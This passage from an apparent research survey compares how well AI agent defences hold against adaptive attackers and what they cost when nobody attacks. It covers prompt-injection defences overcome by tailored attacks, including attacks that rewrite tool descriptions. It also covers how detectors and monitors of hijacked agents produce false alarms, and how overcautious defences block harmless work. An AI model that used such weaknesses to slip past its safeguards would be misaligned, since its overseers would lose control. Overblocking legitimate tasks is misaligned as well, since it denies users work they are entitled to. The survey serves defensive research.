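Training against strong attacks doesn't guarantee that an agent will withstand new ones either, because it learns to resist the attacks it meets. Researchers had found that superhuman Go programs could lose to odd strategies that a good human player would easily beat. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three remedies: training on positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all the defended programs, mostly with variations on the same basic strategy.

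Similarly, Sun and Zheng's video game agent did very well when attackers changed individual pixels, because it could clean up the screen. But *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* later used an image generator to produce false but realistic screens, which defeated existing defences.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, and overcame most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

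### Which systems have faced an adaptive attacker

The table sorts the main systems by whether researchers fitted the attack to the finished defence.

| System | Attack fitted to the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural networks | Yes | Accuracy below 10% |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | Yes | Accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2% |
| Li and colleagues' teams with a compromised member | Yes, with a new attacker for each trained team | Close to the best possible score |
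| Sasnauskas and colleagues' transformer for falsified rewards | Yes, but the trained attackers missed its weakest point | Regret of 24.2, but 38.7 under random changes |
| Simulated robots trained for the worst case | Partly: the strongest of several attacks | Lost between 8% and 83% of their score |
| ARA spam filter | Partly: the spammer knew the chance of being blocked but could only add words | Accuracy of 0.82 to 0.96 |
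| Nous, the memory that caps trust by source | Partly: simulated floods of false statements and false statements passed through a trusted tool | Held only when trust limits were low and followed the original source |
| MMA-RAGᵀ | No: attackers could not see the trust agent | Unknown |
| Vigilance harness | No: each advisor was always helpful or always malicious | Unknown |
| RATION | No: the attacks came from public benchmarks | Unknown |
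| Secure-CUA | No attacks at all | Unknown |
| Chow and colleagues' robot planner | No attacker, only random map errors | Unknown |

The best results under attacks fitted to the defence come from small games, where researchers could train a new attacker with little compute and measure the damage exactly. There is much less such evidence for language-model systems, although their attackers can read published descriptions of the defences and try again as often as they like.

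A transfer cap that the bank enforces has less need of such tests, because it holds even against an attacker who knows about it. RATION's thresholds offer less protection against such an attacker, who can plan for them to rise after each pause.

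## What does robustness cost when nobody attacks?

Most of the messages an agent receives are harmless, so a defence that works well under attack can still make the agent worse overall. The agent may perform its ordinary task less well, or need more time and computation. It may reject good information, such as the news that a supplier really has changed banks, or interrupt people to ask them to approve harmless actions.

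In the payment example, an agent that verifies everything loses 3 per instruction when there are no forgeries. At a forgery rate of 2%, the losses it avoids reduce the net cost to 1.0. Verifying breaks even at 3% and is ahead by 2.0 at 5%.

By the same reasoning, any defence that loses C per unattacked task and saves G per attacked task is worthwhile when the share of attacked tasks exceeds C / (C + G). For verifying, C is 3 and G is 97, so the threshold is 3%.

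### When most alarms are false

Instead of verifying every instruction, an agent can use a detector and react only to its alarms. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 is forged, and the detector catches 95% of forgeries but also flags 2% of genuine instructions. Out of 100,000 instructions, it flags 95 of the 100 forgeries and 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are correct.

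A 4.5% chance of forgery is above the 3% at which the agent should verify, but far below the 70% at which it should ignore the instruction.

| Policy | Average value per instruction |
|---|---|
| Pay everything, with no detector | 9.89 |
| Ignore flagged instructions, pay the rest | 9.79 |
| Verify flagged instructions, pay the rest | 9.92 |
| Verify everything | 6.99 |

An agent that blocks every flagged instruction does worse than one with no detector, because it blocks about 21 genuine instructions for every forgery it stops. If the agent could only pay or block, it should block only when the chance of forgery exceeded 9.1%. Flagged instructions fall below that threshold, so the agent would ignore every alarm and the detector would be useless. Verification makes the alarms useful because it reduces the loss from a false alarm from 10 to 3.

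Some of the systems described earlier have intermediate responses of this kind. Singh and colleagues' trust agent can remove the dangerous part of a document and pass on the rest, and RATION pauses an agent whose activity is unusual but breaks no firm rule.

A graded response still depends on the detector's score. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies detectors whose scores a system uses to block, flag or trust an input, and focuses on attacks that score low. A verification step does not help against these attacks, because the system takes the low score as evidence of safety and the agent never reaches that step.

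### Detectors in realistic conditions

Published tests usually contain far more attacks than an agent would meet in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations of these detectors. None of the evaluations varied that share.

They then tested detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls. One of them gave a randomly chosen attacked run a higher score than a randomly chosen normal run 87.9% of the time. They set its alarm threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. If 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. The share of correct alarms ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless runs looked suspicious.

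By these figures, an alarm was only about four times as likely in an attacked run as in a normal one. If half of all runs were attacks, about 80% of the alarms would be right, but if one run in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% would be. With the values in the payment example, an alarm from this detector would justify verification at an attack rate of 2%, but at one in 1,000 the agent should proceed without verifying.

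False alarms also add up over a task. Agents read far more harmless tool outputs than hostile ones, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how many attacks detectors catch when they wrongly flag only 1% of harmless outputs. Even at that rate, if an agent reads 20 harmless outputs per task and the errors are independent, the detector would raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of tasks.

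False alarms would interrupt some users much more than others. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector wrongly blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts on security topics. Shire and Kim chose these texts to be difficult, so the figure does not estimate the everyday rate. But none of the three detectors they trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while blocking 10% or less of these texts. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but many remained on texts from public sources.

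*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a defence for agents that retrieve documents wrongly flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrievals. This happened mostly because the retrievals contained language that resembled instructions, as technical manuals often do.

### What a cautious rule costs

Caution can also lower an agent's performance when it doesn't use a detector. Venkatesh and colleagues measured this loss for Sun and Zheng's pessimistic Q-learning, in which the agent takes the action with the best worst case over the states it could be in. The method uses worst-case reasoning twice, first to learn the values of actions and then to choose among them. If the protection came from the learned values, a designer could train the agent cautiously and then switch to the ordinary "greedy" rule, which is much faster and takes the action with the highest value in the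 observed state.

To separate the two effects, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a second kind of agent, PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target). It uses the cautious rule to gather experience under attack, but learns ordinary values from that experience. They then tested each set of values with each rule.

The main experiment used the five-by-five grid with the gold and the bomb, and repeated the training with 500 random seeds. Each move cost 1 point and games stopped after 1,000 moves, so a score near −1,000 means the agent wandered until the end. The table gives average scores. The attackers in the third column had trained against the rule they faced, and those facing the worst-case rule could also see which cells the agent considered possible. The last column gives each agent's lowest score across 21 attackers and the case with no attack.

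| Learned values and rule | No attack | Attackers trained on the rule | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, greedy | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic, worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic, greedy | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT, greedy | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT, worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Most of the protection came from the rule used at test time. Judged by the last column, the worst-case rule beat the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds with pessimistic values and on 76.4% with PB-GT values. Pessimistic values gave a smaller advantage, beating PB-GT values on 65.4% of seeds when both agents used the worst-case rule. An agent that trained under attack but learned and acted greedily performed about as well as ordinary Q-learning.

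However, the full pessimistic method scored lower when nobody attacked than against attackers trained to beat it. About 70% of its games without an attack ran to the 1,000-move limit. The main problem was the worst-case rule, since the greedy rule reached a median score of 7 with the same learned values. The worst-case rule was too cautious because the agent seldom knew exactly where it was. Without an attack, the agent could have been in any of 3.6 cells on average, and on such a small grid some of them were often close to the bomb. Under attack, the average fell to 2.5, probably because a false report can rule out more cells than a true one.

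For the full method compared with ordinary Q-learning, C is about 695 and G is about 177. By the break-even formula, the full method would be worthwhile on this grid only if more than about 80% of games were under attack.

The drop in score was much smaller in other tests. Sun and Zheng's own agents lost about one point out of 21 in Pong and about five out of 34 in Freeway. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the small grid is unusual because a one-cell error is large compared with the map, but they have not tested this explanation. They also ran a continuous version of the grid with ten seeds. Without an attack, the pessimistic agent averaged 3.7 and the ordinary agent 4.1, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Against an attacker that searched for damaging observations, the pessimistic agent averaged 2.0 and the ordinary agent −20.8. The pessimistic agent therefore scores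 higher on average if more than about 2% of games are attacked. On five of these seeds, PB-GT values did at least as well as pessimistic values under the worst-case rule, so learning pessimistic values brought no measurable benefit.

In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. Over five seeds, the ordinary and the pessimistic agent both scored 500 without an attack. Random changes to the sensor readings reduced the ordinary agent's score to 291 and the pessimistic agent's to 484. When Venkatesh and colleagues applied the worst-case rule to the ordinary agent's values without further training, it scored 500 under the same changes. This is strong evidence that the protection comes from the rule. But in both continuous tasks, the agent had an exact model of how its actions changed the state. When an attack could change the pole's sensor readings by twice as much,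 an agent using the worst-case rule scored 140 in a test with two seeds.

The worst-case rule took 6.8 times as long per decision as the greedy rule on the small grid, 2.3 times on the continuous grid and 34 times in CartPole. The slowest decision took only about a millisecond, but searching more possible states would take longer.

Venkatesh and colleagues propose using the worst-case rule only when many states remain possible or the best two actions have similar values. They have not tested this, and the first condition could backfire on the small grid. More cells remained possible there when nobody was attacking, so the agent might be more cautious without an attacker than with one.

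### Choosing among several policies during use

An agent with one fixed policy cannot become less cautious when attackers stay away. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed training several policies and choosing among them during use. Its system, PROTECTED, adds policies one at a time, looking each time for one that outperforms all the existing policies against some attacker. It leaves out dominated policies, which some mixture of the others matches or outperforms against every attacker.

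In use, the agent draws one policy at random for each episode, starting with equal probabilities. After the episode it sets the probability of each policy k in proportion to

exp(η × Σ R̂_k).

The sum runs over past episodes. If the agent used policy k in an episode, R̂_k is that episode's total reward divided by the probability of choosing k. Otherwise, R̂_k is zero. Dividing by the probability compensates for the agent seldom trying some policies. The number η sets how quickly the agent shifts towards policies that have done well.

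This procedure has a guarantee even if the attacker keeps changing. With K policies, T episodes and at most H points per episode, the agent's average loss compared with always using the best of its policies is at most

2H × √(K ln K / T).

With five policies and 800 episodes, the guarantee's bound is loose, at about 20% of the maximum score. In the experiments, however, the agent identified its best policy within 800 episodes. It also did better than fixed policies when attacks started and stopped.

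Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object that a self-driving car cannot adapt to an attacker after a crash. If the payment agent chose in this way between paying at once and verifying first, it would have a similar problem, because it would have to pay some forgers before learning that they had become active.

Belaire and colleagues therefore tested PROTECTED without adaptation and compared it with their own method, A3B, which uses a single policy. Given an observation, an A3B agent considers which true states an attacker might have disguised that way, and gives less weight to states from which the attacker could have shown a more disruptive false reading. This resembles adversarial risk analysis in that the agent infers the true state from what the attacker would want to do. The table gives scores without an attack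 and then under a strong trained attacker. WocaR is an earlier method that trains agents to improve their worst-case value.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4,128 / 167 | 5,002 / 427 | 5,794 / −388 | 5,620 / −121 |
| WocaR | 3,136 / 2,387 | 4,594 / 3,895 | 5,220 / 4,148 | 5,421 / 2,779 |
| PROTECTED, after adapting | 3,652 / 2,896 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |
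| PROTECTED, no adaptation | 3,573 / 2,210 | 5,019 / 4,480 | 4,777 / 2,331 | 4,620 / 3,103 |
| A3B | 3,766 / 2,580 | 5,341 / 4,931 | 5,538 / 4,478 | 5,580 / 3,205 |

Without an attack, PROTECTED scored higher than ordinary training on three of the four robots after adapting. Without adaptation, it scored about 18% lower on HalfCheetah and Ant. A3B lost at most 9% on any robot and needed no trial episodes. These results suggest that the trade-off between robustness and performance without an attack is not fixed, at least for simulated robots.

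PROTECTED shifts some of the burden to training, which took about twice as long as for earlier robust methods. Liu and colleagues also prove that some problems require a huge number of policies. In one example with only two states and two actions, the agent needs at least 2^H policies to come close to the best result against every attacker, where H is now the number of steps, so 20 steps require more than a million policies. On the simulated robots, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods.

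In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) describe an agent for drones avoiding moving obstacles that switches online between a standard policy and several robust ones. The agent gives older results less weight so that it can respond when the attacker changes. They report shorter routes and more conflict-free flights under attack than with robust methods that do not adapt.

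### Costs reported for other systems

The next table lists the downsides of robustness that researchers reported for systems covered in this and earlier sections. The tasks and measures differ, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| System | What researchers measured | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARA spam filter | Accuracy on unaltered mail | 0.886 | Not reported |
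| Transformer trained against false rewards | Regret without an attack (lower is better) | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Route planning with CVaR at 3% | Average trip score | 50.2 | 29.6 |
| Vigilance harness | Tasks solved with good advice | 91.1% | 73.9% |
| Nous, with trust limited by source | Accuracy when true corrections came through a distrusted channel | 100% | 54% |
| MMA-RAGᵀ | Average response time | 2.59 seconds | 8.64 seconds |
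| RATION on AgentDyn | Tasks completed | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | Tasks completed | 86.0% | 42.5% |
| Secure-CUA | Website tasks completed | 55.1% | 53.6% |

The more an agent needs good information, the more it loses by refusing it. In the tests by Robinson and colleagues, good advice raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by 28.3 percentage points but Claude Opus 4.8's by only 3.3. An agent built on Claude would therefore have lost little in those tests by ignoring its advisor.

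RATION's loss of 5 points on AgentDyn is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 12 points. In the telecom part of DTap, it increased token use by about a third. With a defence that chose its tools in advance, the agent used less than half as many tokens as it did with no defence, but only because it did so little. It completed 16% of the attacked tasks, compared with 81% when undefended.

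Du and colleagues tested RATION against attacks tuned to it in the telecom part of DTap, so the earlier table of adaptive attackers should list it as tested. The most effective kind of attack succeeded 15.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the benchmark's own attacks. Most of the successful attacks changed the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%.

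### Measuring costs and attack losses together

To decide whether a defence is worthwhile, researchers would need to use the same units, such as money, to measure the losses it causes when nobody attacks and the attack losses it prevents, then combine the two using realistic attack rates. They should also set alarm thresholds before the test, since a company cannot adjust a threshold to attacks it has not yet seen.

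Separate tests with and without attacks are enough for a defence that never changes, because researchers can use the break-even formula to combine the results for any attack rate. An agent that learns needs a longer test, because after 999 harmless messages it may have become so trusting that it accepts a hostile one it would have rejected at the start. Researchers would have to run 100,000 tasks in realistic order to observe 100 attacks at a rate of one in 1,000. They would also need to record how often attackers try under each defence, since a visible defence may discourage some of them.
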